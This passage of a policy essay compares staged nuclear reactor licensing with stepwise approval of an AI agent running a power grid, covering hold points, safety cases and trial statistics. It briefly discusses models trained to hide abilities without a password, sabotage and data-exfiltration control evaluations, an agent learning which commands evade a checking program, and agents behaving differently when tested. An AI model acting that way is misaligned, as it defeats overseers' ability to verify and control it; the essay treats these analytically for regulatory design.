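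Anderljung and colleagues argue that a license for release alone would come too late, because someone might steal a model before its release. Companies also let employees and paid testers use models well before the public can, and may never intend to release some of them. A development license could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues found precedents in the rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone flies them, and for dangerous pathogens.

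Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full procedure, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A new federal agency would run it, and a developer would need the agency's approval to move from each stage to the next.

| Stage | What happens | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer plans a model and discusses it informally with the agency. | A report on how much computing power the developer will use. Most projects that need 10^26 calculations or fewer leave the process here. |
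| Before training | A board of agency officials and outside experts examines the model's design, the training schedule, the developer's forecast of its abilities, the safety measures and the security of the data centers. | An authorization to train. |
| Training | The developer tests saved versions of the model against the forecast, and the board can stop the training if the model is far ahead of it. Meanwhile, the agency lists the requirements for release and the developer plans a test for each. | The agency accepts the list, the test plan and the final model. |
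| Showing compliance | The developer runs the tests. The agency has full access to the model, repeats some of the tests and can add its own. | A document stating where and how the developer may deploy the model, with instructions for keeping it safe. |
| After release | The developer repeats tests, reports incidents and admits inspectors. | No set end. The agency can suspend or revoke the certification. |

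The authorization to train resembles a construction permit, since it lets the developer make the model but doesn't guarantee that anyone may use it. The list of requirements resembles the criteria in a combined license, except that the agency writes it while the model is in training. The developer therefore commits its money before it knows all the requirements. By Salvador's figures, the most capable models of 2024 cost more than $100 million to train, and a billion-dollar model was likely by 2027. *Certified Safe* describes drafting a complete list as one of the hardest problems in the scheme, because nobody can be sure of having thought of every danger.

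A developer whose model fails a requirement can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat much of the testing, or ask for permission to use the model in a narrower setting where the requirement does not apply.

This last option matters a great deal for Douglas's worry, and in this respect AI suits staged approval better than reactors do. Refusing to let a reactor run destroys almost all of the investment in it. A model that is not safe enough to switch power lines alone can still forecast demand at step 1, or do work unrelated to the grid. If an approving body refuses step 3, the developer loses one market for its model, so the body should find refusal easier than telling a utility to write off $5 billion.

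The grid company's own spending is harder to reuse. Suppose it expects to reach step 3 within a year and cuts its controllers from twenty to eight. If the approving body then refuses, the company can truthfully reply that eight people cannot run the grid safely without the agent. This would put pressure on the body to approve on safety grounds, which are harder for a regulator to ignore than financial ones. The body could prevent this by requiring, as a condition of step 2, that the company keep enough staff to run the grid without the agent until step 3 is approved.

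Mark and Scher (2025) add a legal version of the same concern in *Governing AI R&D*, which names the NRC's construction permit and operating license as a useful model for AI, alongside the approval of aircraft and medicines. The US Constitution requires the government to follow fair procedures when it takes away something a person or company is entitled to. A developer that had spent heavily, perhaps even before training began, might argue that it had come to expect a license and was entitled to one.

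Courts require more than a one-sided hope before they recognize an entitlement. In a 1972 case that Mark and Scher discuss, a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university did not renew it. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state exactly when an entitlement begins, and to let licenses lapse unless the holder renews them in time. They leave open whether the government might have to compensate a developer for a model the developer could not release. They also conclude that no existing agency has the power to run such a scheme, so Congress would have to create it.

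The 1956 construction permit is a good example of this kind of drafting. It made an operating license depend on evidence that did not yet exist, and the company's lawyers could not later claim that anyone had misled the company.

### A trained model works at once

Separate decisions work for reactors largely because a finished reactor with no fuel in it is inert. If the regulator refuses an operating license at that point, there is nothing dangerous to clean up. The owner could hardly run the reactor in secret, since fuel arrives in guarded shipments, loading takes days and inspectors are on site.

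Training an AI model creates the hazard. When training ends, the developer has files that its employees can run immediately and copy within hours, and that a thief could steal. Refusing to allow the model's release does not remove those files.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine internal deployment, in which a system is available only within the organization that developed it. They report that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. They expect these periods to lengthen and some systems never to be released outside the company. A developer gains a lot from an AI system that can do its researchers' work, and it may not want competitors to have the same help.

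They also give reasons why a model could be more dangerous inside the company than outside. Developers often train a public model to refuse harmful requests, while their researchers also work with versions that refuse nothing. An internal agent might have access to the company's code and computing clusters, and to the systems that train and monitor its successor. The company also has less commercial reason to make an internal system safe, since no customer sees it fail.

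Much of this is inferred from incentives. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there was no public evidence of what access companies gave their internal systems. The GPT-4 example is also less worrying than it sounds, because OpenAI spent much of those six months testing the model and making it safer, which regulators would want under any licensing scheme. But the argument does not depend on how any one company behaved. If only release requires approval, a developer can use a model in its own data centers with the freedom of step 3 or 4 while the approving body is still considering whether a grid company may use it at step 1.

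Salvador's scheme would in principle cover internal use, since the developer needs approval for each setting in which it deploys the model, but this would be hard to enforce. *Certified Safe* describes how a company could copy a model as soon as the supervised training ended and quietly give it to its engineers, or get one model approved and deploy another. Researchers have also shown that a developer can train a model to hide its abilities from anyone who lacks a password.

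Salvador's main proposed defense against secret internal use is to protect whistleblowers. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced their emissions during laboratory tests, and regulators learned the truth when an employee ignored instructions and told them. A developer that needs a new approval every year or so also has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, but that reason is weakest when a model is so valuable that the company no longer cares much about the next approval.

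The rules for dangerous germs and new pesticides may be a better guide than a construction permit. Stix and colleagues note that a US laboratory must register with the government and show that it has safety and security measures in place before it may possess certain pathogens. A manufacturer generally needs a permit to test an unregistered pesticide, long before it can sell one. Requiring permission before the danger arises would, for AI, mean a hold point before training and another between the end of training and ordinary use by the developer's staff. Because testing requires running the model, the developer would need limited permission to run it before ordinary use is approved, much as the NRC can license a new reactor for low power only.

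Stix and colleagues themselves propose a milder arrangement, in which each company would set up a team to test systems before internal use and a board to decide whether that use could go ahead. Safeguards would take effect if tests showed certain dangerous abilities. The board could consist of outside experts, which would be better than leaving the decision to the people who want to use the model, but the company would still appoint them.

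The grid company has a smaller version of the same problem. Only a controller's confirmation separates step 2 from step 3, and removing it might take one change to a settings file. The company could make that change during a busy night with no ill intent, and nobody outside the company would know.

The program that enforces the agent's limits could restore some of the separation if it accepted new limits only when the company and the approving body had each entered a key. The equipment for step 3 could then be fully installed in the control room but do nothing until the body agreed, which would be the nearest equivalent to a reactor without fuel. This arrangement would not affect what the developer did with the same model in its own data centers.

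## Raising power in approved steps

A regulator can still control how quickly a reactor approaches full power after letting the utility load fuel, by requiring approval at set stopping points. The third premise requires similar stopping points for AI. France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, is a useful example because the regulator published its decision at each one.

### Three agreements at Flamanville

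The state-owned utility EDF began building Flamanville 3 in 2007 and expected to finish in 2012. It applied to commission the reactor in June 2021 and updated the application nine times. France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, approved the application on May 7, 2024, after nearly 600 inspections during construction.

This authorization covered fuel loading, testing and normal operation. EDF could load the fuel without asking again, provided it had itself checked that the core and the plant met the requirements. But the annex to ASN's *Décision no 2024-DC-0780* (2024) required the regulator's agreement for three later steps and listed the evidence EDF had to send for each.

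| Hold point | Main evidence | Request | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction | Test results since loading, proof that the core matched its design, and a list of unrepaired defects with a reason and a deadline for each | August 30, 2024 | September 2, 2024 |
| Above 25% of full power | Results of physics tests up to 25%, and proof that the system protecting the core worked and had cautious settings | January 21, 2025 | January 31, 2025 |
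| Above 80% | Results of tests up to 80%, recent modifications, and an updated list of unrepaired defects | December 2, 2025 | December 12, 2025 |

ASN's *Décision no CODEP-CAE-047644* (2024) gives the dates for the first chain reaction. ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025) and *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025) give the dates for the later steps. ASN became ASNR in January 2025, when it merged with its technical adviser.

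EDF waited a total of 23 days for these three answers, out of the 19 months between the authorization and full power. ASN was already receiving information before each request arrived, so the fact that it agreed every time does not necessarily mean it was a rubber stamp. EDF had to report on its tests at least weekly, and ASN made five unannounced inspections before the first chain reaction. For the 80% decision, EDF had to send a first version of its file after the tests at 60%. ASN may have been lenient about notice, since the annex called for four working days before the first chain reaction and EDF seems to have given about two, unless its letter of August 30 replaced an earlier one.

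The 25% level has a physical basis. According to ASN, different systems protect the core above that level, so good results below it do not show that those systems work.

EDF had to tell ASN about any problem it ran into that its request had not mentioned. If ASN considered the repair significant, the first agreement lapsed and EDF needed a new one before starting the reactor.

### What went wrong on the way up

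The chain reaction at Flamanville 3 began on September 3, 2024, and the reactor shut down automatically the next morning. Staff had been careless when entering settings into the control system, as ASNR's *Lettre de suite des inspections réalisées en 2025* (2025) later explained. A second automatic shutdown followed within two weeks, according to Reuters' *France's EDF investigates second automatic shutdown at Flamanville 3 reactor*, and EDF said more were likely before the reactor reached full power.

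Inspectors visited on September 10 and 11 to establish the cause of the first shutdown and spot-check settings in the protection system. On January 17, four days before EDF asked to go above 25%, they watched staff do the same kind of task again, starting with the briefing. They were satisfied with the work but questioned whether EDF had analyzed all the consequences of its changes. This follow-up is the best evidence that the hold points made a difference, because the regulator went back to a specific failure before it allowed more power.

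EDF reported more safety events than ASN had expected, even for a new reactor. About a third were at level 1, the lowest of seven on the international scale. The vast majority came from human error or poor organization rather than faulty equipment.

Two of the more serious equipment problems appeared after the regulator had agreed to the 25% step. In February 2025, staff found that part of a backup cooling system had lost capacity. They then found similar damage in a second part, which was there in case the first failed. Both were damaged because EDF had not stored the idle circuits as the designers intended, and this could have become a common-cause failure. The reactor was off the grid until April while EDF worked on the cooling system and the turbine. ASNR dates the move past 25% to April, so EDF apparently could not use January's permission for some time.

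Then a valve that protects the main cooling circuit from excess pressure began to leak. EDF stopped the leak in April, but it returned on June 19 and interrupted the tests. According to ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 16 juillet 2025* (2025), the inspectors thought EDF had prepared the repair well overall. But two of the three technicians had never worked on these valves, and EDF had not let them practice on the model it kept at the site. The inspectors told EDF to make better use of the model and to find the root cause of the leaks.

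EDF had also set a separate 80% cap on the reactor's power as a precaution connected with its temperature control. In May 2025, ASNR's *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2025-028804* (2025) let EDF remove this cap, four weeks after EDF applied. EDF still had to wait until December for permission to go above 80%. A limit on an AI agent could likewise exist for two reasons, and resolving one would not resolve the other.

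The Flamanville EPR reached full power on December 14, 2025, but the start-up process was not yet complete. Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026) reported that in September 2026 EDF was preparing to shut the reactor down for almost a year to carry out its first full inspection and replace the lid of the reactor vessel. In 2018, ASN had limited how long the old lid could be used. EDF must send a final report on the start-up within six months of restarting the reactor.

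### Who decides in other countries

In the United States, the utility normally decides whether to raise power to the next level. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (Regulatory Guide 1.68) describes the tests that the agency's staff would accept. At each power level, NRC inspectors confirm that the utility has compared the results with its predictions, extrapolated the results, and judged it "reasonable and prudent" to go on.

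Power Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing* reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority ran more than 40 tests on its Watts Bar 2 reactor and paused at 30, 50 and 75 percent of full power. After the NRC cleared Vogtle 3's owners to load fuel, it did not have to make any further findings before they started the reactor, Utility Dive reported. Vogtle 4's operator notified the NRC when the reactor finished its power ascension tests in April 2024, according to the NRC's *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4* (2024).

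The NRC used to keep more of these decisions for itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it often gave a new plant a license limited to 5 percent of full power, and the commissioners voted separately on whether to allow more. A reactor at 5 percent builds up far less radioactive material, and operators have more time to respond if something fails, so the NRC did not require approved emergency plans for the surrounding area at this stage. Shoreham could therefore run at low power without the county's cooperation. The plant's opponents had objected that even a brief run would contaminate a reactor that might never open. The run did contaminate the reactor, and the plant never opened.

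Britain separates permission to be a nuclear operator from permission to take each step. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants one license for a site, sometimes well before construction, if it is satisfied with the site and the company's ability to manage safety there. It then sets hold points, which the company needs permission to pass. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) lists typical ones, including the first concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, the arrival of fuel and the first chain reaction. The company usually has to submit a safety case at each hold point. None of the typical hold points is a power level, although ONR can add others.

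In Finland the government grants the operating license, while the regulator, STUK, controls the start-up. The government licensed Olkiluoto 3, a reactor of the same type as Flamanville 3, in March 2019. STUK allowed fuel loading two years later and the first chain reaction in December 2021. The owner also needed STUK's permission before some of the later power increases.

None of these countries has had a serious accident during the start-up of a large modern reactor, so their records do not show that the French method is safer than the American one. But the American method depends on things that AI lacks. The NRC has reviewed the test program in advance, most designs are familiar, and physicists can predict fairly precisely what each test should show. Combining the British arrangement with French hold points looks more suitable for the grid agent. The approving body could license the grid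 company once, begin inspecting it early, and decide on each increase in the agent's authority separately.

### Diablo Canyon and Quad Cities

In September 1981 the NRC gave Pacific Gas and Electric a low-power license for the first reactor at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast a few miles from an offshore earthquake fault. Within days, the company found that engineers had confused the drawings of the plant's two mirror-image reactors when calculating how much shaking some of the equipment had to withstand. The NRC suspended the license in November, before the company had loaded any fuel.

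An independent review of the design found more errors, and the company spent the next two years on checks and repairs. The NRC then restored permission in stages, allowing fuel loading in November 1983, low power in April 1984 and full power that November.

The low-power tests would probably not have revealed the mistake, because a badly supported pipe can work perfectly at 5 percent of full power, and even at 100 percent, until there is an earthquake. Stepwise approval helped by ensuring that the reactor was still empty when the error was found, so the NRC could stop everything without having to deal with a radioactive core. But the NRC's reviewers had missed the error, and the company found it only after receiving the license. The French rule that an agreement can lapse is designed for errors discovered after approval.

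At the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, by contrast, a fault appeared only at higher power. Utilities can apply for a power uprate, which lets an existing reactor run above its original maximum. Some uprates add less than 2 percent, mainly by measuring power more accurately, while the largest, called extended uprates, can add up to 20 percent. In December 2001 the NRC approved an increase of almost 18 percent for both reactors at Quad Cities, which had been running since the early 1970s.

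About three months after Unit 2 went to the higher power, a metal plate broke off its steam dryer, a large structure at the top of the reactor vessel that removes water droplets from the steam. The company repaired the dryer, but it cracked again in 2003. That year a piece also broke off the dryer in Unit 1. Engineers eventually traced the main cause to steam rushing past side branches in the pipes. At certain speeds the steam produced a strong tone, as blowing across the top of a bottle does, and the pressure waves shook the dryers. The company had to run the reactors at their old power for long periods and replaced both dryers in 2005.

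Almost thirty years of operation at the old power had given little warning, because this kind of vibration can increase sharply with a small rise in steam flow. Smaller power increases alone would not have solved the problem, because metal fatigue takes time and a pause of a few days at each level could have ended before the first crack appeared. The dryer had also received too little attention because it has no safety function of its own, although loose pieces of it can damage or jam safety equipment.

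The NRC now has separate guidance for reviewing the tests that follow a large uprate, *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs*. When it approved a 20 percent increase at Vermont Yankee in 2006, it also departed from its usual practice by requiring the owner to stop at every 5 percent, send in its data on the dryer, and wait 96 hours after the NRC received them. The agency was willing to use hold points much like the French ones once it had a specific reason for concern about the next increase.

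### Where to put the hold points for an agent

A reactor's power is a single number that instruments measure continuously, but an agent's authority has several dimensions, such as the size, speed and reversibility of its actions, with no agreed unit for combining them. If the grid company raises the agent's limit from 50 to 60 megawatts per command but gives controllers 40 seconds instead of 30 to cancel each command, nobody can tell from these figures alone whether the agent has gained or lost authority.

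At Flamanville, the regulator put a hold point at 25% power, where the reactor would begin to depend on a different protection. The approving body could look for the same kind of boundary in the control room, without first agreeing on a scale for autonomy.

Grids already have at least one such boundary. Grid operators normally keep enough spare generation ready to cover the sudden loss of the largest power station. Suppose the company keeps 400 megawatts in reserve. If the agent can move at most 150 megawatts to the wrong place before someone stops it, the grid should cope much as it does when a power station fails. The same mistake with 500 megawatts could cause a blackout. A sensible hold point would be well below 400 megawatts, perhaps at 200, because a power station might fail while the agent was making its mistake.

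The hold points might then look like this, again with invented figures.

| Hold point | New authority | Protection that no longer applies in full |
|---|---|---|
| First live connection | Sending commands that a controller has confirmed | The physical gap between the agent and the switches |
| First unconfirmed command | Moving up to 10 megawatts at a time | A person's decision on every command |
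| First line switching | Opening and closing listed lines | Easy reversal, since a line may not close again after a fault elsewhere |
| More than 200 megawatts in an hour | Larger movements between power stations | A comfortable margin of spare generation |
| Running the grid | All routine decisions | Controllers who could take over at once |

The license sketched earlier allowed the agent to move power and switch lines from the first day of step 3. This table puts them in separate steps, because a year of moving power would not test the protection that line switching needs. The last step is still much larger than the others. If the company asked to go from 200 megawatts to running the whole grid in one step, the body would have to add hold points in between or refuse. It might first let the agent run one small district whose failure could not spread.

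For each hold point, the body could publish a list of required evidence in advance, as ASN did, including every known fault the company has chosen not to fix. It could also set a minimum time at each level. Quad Cities is a reason to make this long enough for slow problems to appear. A grid agent, for example, should probably go through a winter and a summer demand peak before it gets more authority. The agreement should lapse if the company discovers a serious problem that was not in its application.

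### Small increases that add up

Between hold points, the company would want to adjust the agent without asking for approval each time. Suppose the company may change any limit by up to 10 percent without approval. If it raises the limit per command by 10 percent every month, a limit of 50 megawatts grows to about 157 megawatts after a year, even though each change follows the rule.

The company could also make small changes in several places. The amount of power the agent can misplace is roughly the size of each command multiplied by how often it sends one and how long people take to notice and stop it. If all three grow by 10 percent, the total grows by about a third, unless the hourly limit prevents it. People could take longer to respond without anyone making a decision about the agent, for example if the company had fewer people on the night shift.

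A better rule would measure increases from the last full review instead of the last change. The company would calculate the most power that the agent could misplace before someone stopped it, and would need new approval once that figure had risen by more than 10 percent since the review, no matter how many small changes were involved. Changes that can't be measured in megawatts, such as a new kind of action, another region or a second active copy, would always need approval.

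This still leaves a gap if the body itself approves many small increases in a row, comparing each only with the one before. It could close the gap by repeating the full review whenever the total has grown by half, even if it approved every increase along the way.

The same problem arises within a single day. An agent with a limit of 150 megawatts an hour can move 1,200 megawatts in an eight-hour shift without exceeding it. The program that checks the agent's commands should therefore also cap how far the grid may drift from the last plan a controller approved. At the cap, the agent would have to wait for a person to accept the new position.

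An agent's authority can increase without anyone deciding to raise it, and these increases are the hardest to notice. If controllers at step 2 stop reading the commands they confirm, the agent has much of the authority of step 3, even though the written limits haven't changed. The body could require the company to log how long controllers take to decide on each command and how often they cancel one. It could also have the company occasionally insert a bad command, which the checking program would block, to see whether the controllers catch it. If they missed more than an agreed share, the agreement for step 2 would lapse until the company fixed the problem.

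This is easier for a grid than for most other work, because grid engineers already know roughly how large a failure their system can absorb. A company that lets an agent buy supplies can similarly work out how much money it could afford to lose in a day. Nobody has identified a comparable limit for an agent with a web browser and a whole computer, so the approving body would have little basis for deciding which increase needed a hold point.

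## What evidence would justify the next step

After choosing its hold points, the approving body has to decide what evidence would let the grid company pass each one. The company will probably argue that if controllers have approved 300,000 of the agent's commands without a mishap, it should be allowed to send small ones without approval. This argument relies on the fourth premise, that performance at one step is evidence about the next. The premise works well for reactors, largely because physicists can predict most of the results before the first test.

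### What a reactor applicant has to show

The main evidence for a reactor is in its preliminary and final safety analysis reports. For a combined license, the eCFR's *§ 52.79 Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report* requires the final report to include the design bases, which state what each important piece of equipment must do and under what conditions.

Much of the final report is about accidents. Engineers assume a failure, such as a large pipe breaking, and calculate what happens next. They must make pessimistic assumptions, such as a vital piece of safety equipment failing at the same time. The results must stay within fixed limits. For example, after a pipe break in an ordinary water-cooled reactor, the metal tubes that hold the fuel may not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

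This kind of analysis shows whether the plant would survive a given accident, but not how likely the accident is. Engineers estimate that likelihood with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, trace the further failures that would lead to a damaged core, and combine the probabilities. Suppose a backup pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. Two such pumps would both fail only once in a million attempts if their failures were independent. But if one failure in 20 has a common cause that disables both pumps, such as the same maintenance mistake, both will fail about once in 20,000 attempts, which is 50 times as often.

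The NRC adopted numerical objectives for these risks in 1986. Under these objectives, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer in the area. About 200 in every 100,000 Americans die of cancer each year, based on figures in a lecture by Kadak (2008), so the second objective allows roughly two extra deaths a year per million people.

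The 1986 policy was not a regulation, and the NRC (1997) later noted that it set no number for core damage. According to the NRC (2000), the advisory committee recommended in 1998 a fundamental goal of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Kadak lists the same figure as a subsidiary goal.

Nobody can test a reactor for 10,000 years, so the estimate comes from the records of many pumps, valves and generators and a model of how they work together. The accident record suggests some caution about such estimates. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years. Several were old designs, so this does not refute the lower estimates for newer plants. But at Fukushima a single flood knocked out most of the backup power, and a calculation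 that leaves out the flood will underestimate the risk.

### Predicting full power from low power

Physicists first test a reactor close to zero power, where the chain reaction produces almost no heat. They measure how strongly the control rods absorb neutrons and how the reaction responds to a small change in temperature. At this level, doubling the number of neutrons doubles the reaction rate everywhere in the core, so physicists can learn a good deal about how the core will behave at higher power from measurements at a tiny fraction of full power.

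As the power rises, heat changes how the reactor behaves. Hot uranium absorbs more neutrons, and warm water slows them less effectively. Engineers calculate these effects from known equations and check the calculations with tests at each power level. Some of the extrapolation is simple. If water flows through the core at a constant rate and warms by 8°C at a quarter of full power, it should warm by about 32°C at full power. If it warms by 20°C at half power instead of 16°C, the engineers know that something is wrong before they raise the power further.

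Extrapolating from low-power tests fails when something new starts to happen at higher power, like the vibration that cracked the steam dryers at Quad Cities. The tests are good evidence only to the extent that engineers know which mechanisms will operate at full power.

The NRC applies similar reasoning when a company wants to use evidence from another reactor. Under the October 2026 rule on demonstration reactors, an applicant must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A grid company could be asked for a similar list of everything that will change between step 2 and step 3. But nobody has equations for predicting how those changes would affect an AI agent.

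### Safety cases for AI

Without such equations, the company needs another way to connect its evidence to its conclusion. One option is a safety case, which consists of a claim, its scope, an argument for the claim and the evidence the argument depends on.

For the first unconfirmed commands, the company might claim that the agent can move up to 10 megawatts at a time in one region, in normal conditions, without causing a power cut. It could argue that the grid can absorb the agent's worst possible mistake, and support this with simulations and with tests of the program that checks commands. Or it could argue that the agent hardly ever makes serious mistakes, which would require evidence about the agent itself.

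In *Safety Cases*, an early paper on the subject, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four main ways to argue that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

Applying these options to the grid shows why the fourth premise is difficult. At step 1, the company can say that the agent has no connection to the switches. At step 3, the company relies mainly on controls, and at step 4, where the agent runs everything, it has to show that the agent is trustworthy. Each step therefore requires a different argument, and good evidence for one may be almost useless for the next. For example, years of tests showing that the checking program blocks large commands would not help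 show that the agent can be trusted without it.

The argument from controls is the best developed. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) considers a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to send out confidential data. Testers would make a version of the model that deliberately tries to do this, and see whether the safeguards stop it. The company would not have to prove that the agent means well, but it would have to show that the testers had brought out the model's full ability, that the safeguards would work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk was cautious. This approach resembles a reactor's accident analysis, which also relies on pessimistic assumptions.

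Developers have also begun to write such arguments about models that people already use. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage work it had been given, which it concluded was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. Such disagreement helps an approving body see which parts of the argument the conclusion depends on.

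A safety case can also look better than it is. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that companies may produce documents instead of justified judgments, especially now that AI can write the documents. He proposes that each person involved in a decision state what they understand about the system, so that others can challenge it. The method is still in development, but an approving body could adopt a simple version now. For example, it could require the grid company's manager to explain, without notes or an AI assistant, why the agent's worst command could not black out the city.

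### What nuclear regulators have concluded about AI

Nuclear regulators have tried writing safety cases for AI themselves. In 2025 and 2026, Britain's ONR ran a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies worked through proposed uses of AI before any formal application. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes mock safety cases built on the claims that the requirements are clear enough, that the system meets them at first, and that it will continue to meet them.

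One use was checking radiographs of welds. The AI would pass the welds it classified as sound, and a radiographer would examine the rest and a sample of those it had passed. The other use was sorting and characterizing nuclear waste. In the sorting system, the AI identified about 80 percent of the items it was meant to find, and a separate detector without AI would check their radioactivity. The existing manual process puts no waste in the wrong category, and the companies wanted to work faster without introducing such errors.

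ONR found no fundamental reason these uses would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation. This is encouraging, but it covers very little of what the grid agent would do, because both uses involved models that had learned a single task from labeled examples and would not change in operation. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, as ONR (2026) said when it announced them.

The more useful findings are that a company moving an AI system to a new use could carry over general lessons but would have to reassess the safety case, and that those lessons would be less valuable if people relied more on the AI in the new use. People do rely more on the AI in step 3 than in step 2. An earlier sandbox, reported in World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, went further and recommended assuming that existing training data is no longer adequate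 when an AI system moves to a new operation or phase, and analyzing the hazards of each way of deploying it.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. It adds that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. A probabilistic risk assessment of the grid would therefore lack a reliable failure probability for the agent.

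The joint paper sorts uses of AI by how independently the system acts and how much harm its failure could do. The hardest cases are those where both are high and a person has no time to check the output. In these cases, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to cope when it doesn't. The regulators suggest using conventional systems to limit what the AI can do, as the checking program would for the grid agent.

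Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for ONR, explains why testing is so weak. Engineers test ordinary software at the edges of its permitted range because they understand its logic well enough to infer what happens in between. An AI model can fail far from any obvious edge, so even if the grid agent handles demand of 2,000 and 2,100 megawatts correctly, the engineers cannot be sure it will handle 2,050.

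Adelard also argues that people often have to judge each test result, which makes very large tests impractical. This is less of a problem for the grid, since a simulator can calculate whether a command would overload a line. But the simulator would have to model the grid accurately, and it could test the agent only in situations that somebody had thought to include.

The consultancy recommends developing methods for "limited control" before attempting full autonomy. Its definition of limited control includes changing a setting within a fixed limit without an operator's approval, which is close to step 3. It thinks full autonomy is likely to be acceptable only where failure would not affect safety, or where outside constraints keep every possible action safe. On that view, no one could now justify step 4.

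### How many clean trials are enough

The grid company might argue that a long enough record without a bad command would show that the regulators are too pessimistic. Suppose each command has the same probability *p* of being bad, independent of the others. The chance of *n* commands in a row without a bad one is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of *n* commands without a bad one would have been less than 5 percent. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound.

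The evidence can be easy to gather when the target is modest. For example, the weld inspection system's developers want to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it detects at least 90 percent of serious defects. They could do this by testing it on 29 welds with serious defects, chosen to represent those it will meet in use, provided it finds every one.

Showing that fewer than one command in 100,000 is bad takes about 300,000 clean trials. The license sketched earlier allows one command every two minutes, or 720 a day, which gives these times:

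| Rate the company wants to rule out | Clean commands needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, or about five bad commands a week | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 1 in 100,000, or two or three a year | 300,000 | 14 months |
| 1 in 2.6 million, or one every ten years | 7.9 million | 30 years |

A single bad command in the second test would raise the number of trials needed to about 474,000. Driverless cars have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about twelve and a half years.

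Twenty grid companies could pool their records and finish the 30-year test in 18 months, but only if they all used the same agent in similar conditions and the agent did not change during that time.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Thirty commands on a quiet afternoon may be almost the same test repeated thirty times. If the agent's mistakes depend on the weather, the number of different days matters more than the number of commands. 300,000 commands cover only about 417 days, and a clean record over that period is consistent with two or three bad days a year. If the agent has trouble only in major storms, and the period included twelve, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 22 percent per storm.

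The company can make the task easier by relying on the checking program as well as the agent. Suppose it shows that the agent sends a dangerous command less than once in 1,000 times, and that the program misses fewer than one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command should reach the switches less than once in a million times. Engineers can establish the agent's rate with a few thousand trials and the program's rate by testing a simple program thoroughly. Reactor risk assessments reach very low numbers in the same way, and this is the best argument for approving step 3. The argument fails if the agent tends to produce the commands that the program misses, whether because both rely on the same faulty sensor or because the agent has learned which commands get through.

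### What a supervised record leaves out

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble the use the company wants approved. Records from step 2 come from a different arrangement, in which a controller approved each command.

The better the controllers are at catching bad commands, the less a clean record shows about the agent alone. Suppose they catch 90 percent. After 300,000 approved commands without a bad one, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 approved commands is bad. But this is the rate for the agent and the controllers together. The agent alone could be proposing a bad command about once in 10,000 times. At step 3, where it would act alone 720 times a day, that could mean 26 bad commands a year. If the controllers catch 99 percent, the agent could be proposing bad commands ten times as often as that with the same clean record.

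The company can partly fix this by counting every command the agent proposes, including those that controllers cancel, and the approving body should require it to do so. But a controller might cancel a good command out of caution, or approve a bad one that happens to do no harm, so experts would have to review a sample of both cancelled and approved commands.

Even a perfect count would leave out situations that arise only when nobody intervenes. Suppose the agent tends to move 2 megawatts too much each time. No controller would cancel a command over that, and at step 2 a controller who noticed the grid drifting would correct it. At step 3, thirty such errors in the same direction would add up to 60 megawatts in an hour. The agent would then have to manage a grid that its own errors had unbalanced, possibly for the first time.

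The controllers may also have kept the difficult work for themselves. If they turned the agent off whenever a storm approached, its record includes no operation during storms. The company could exclude storms from the step 3 license, but someone would have to recognize an approaching storm early enough to take over.

### Agents that respond to being tested

A reactor behaves in the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. There is growing evidence that AI agents may not.

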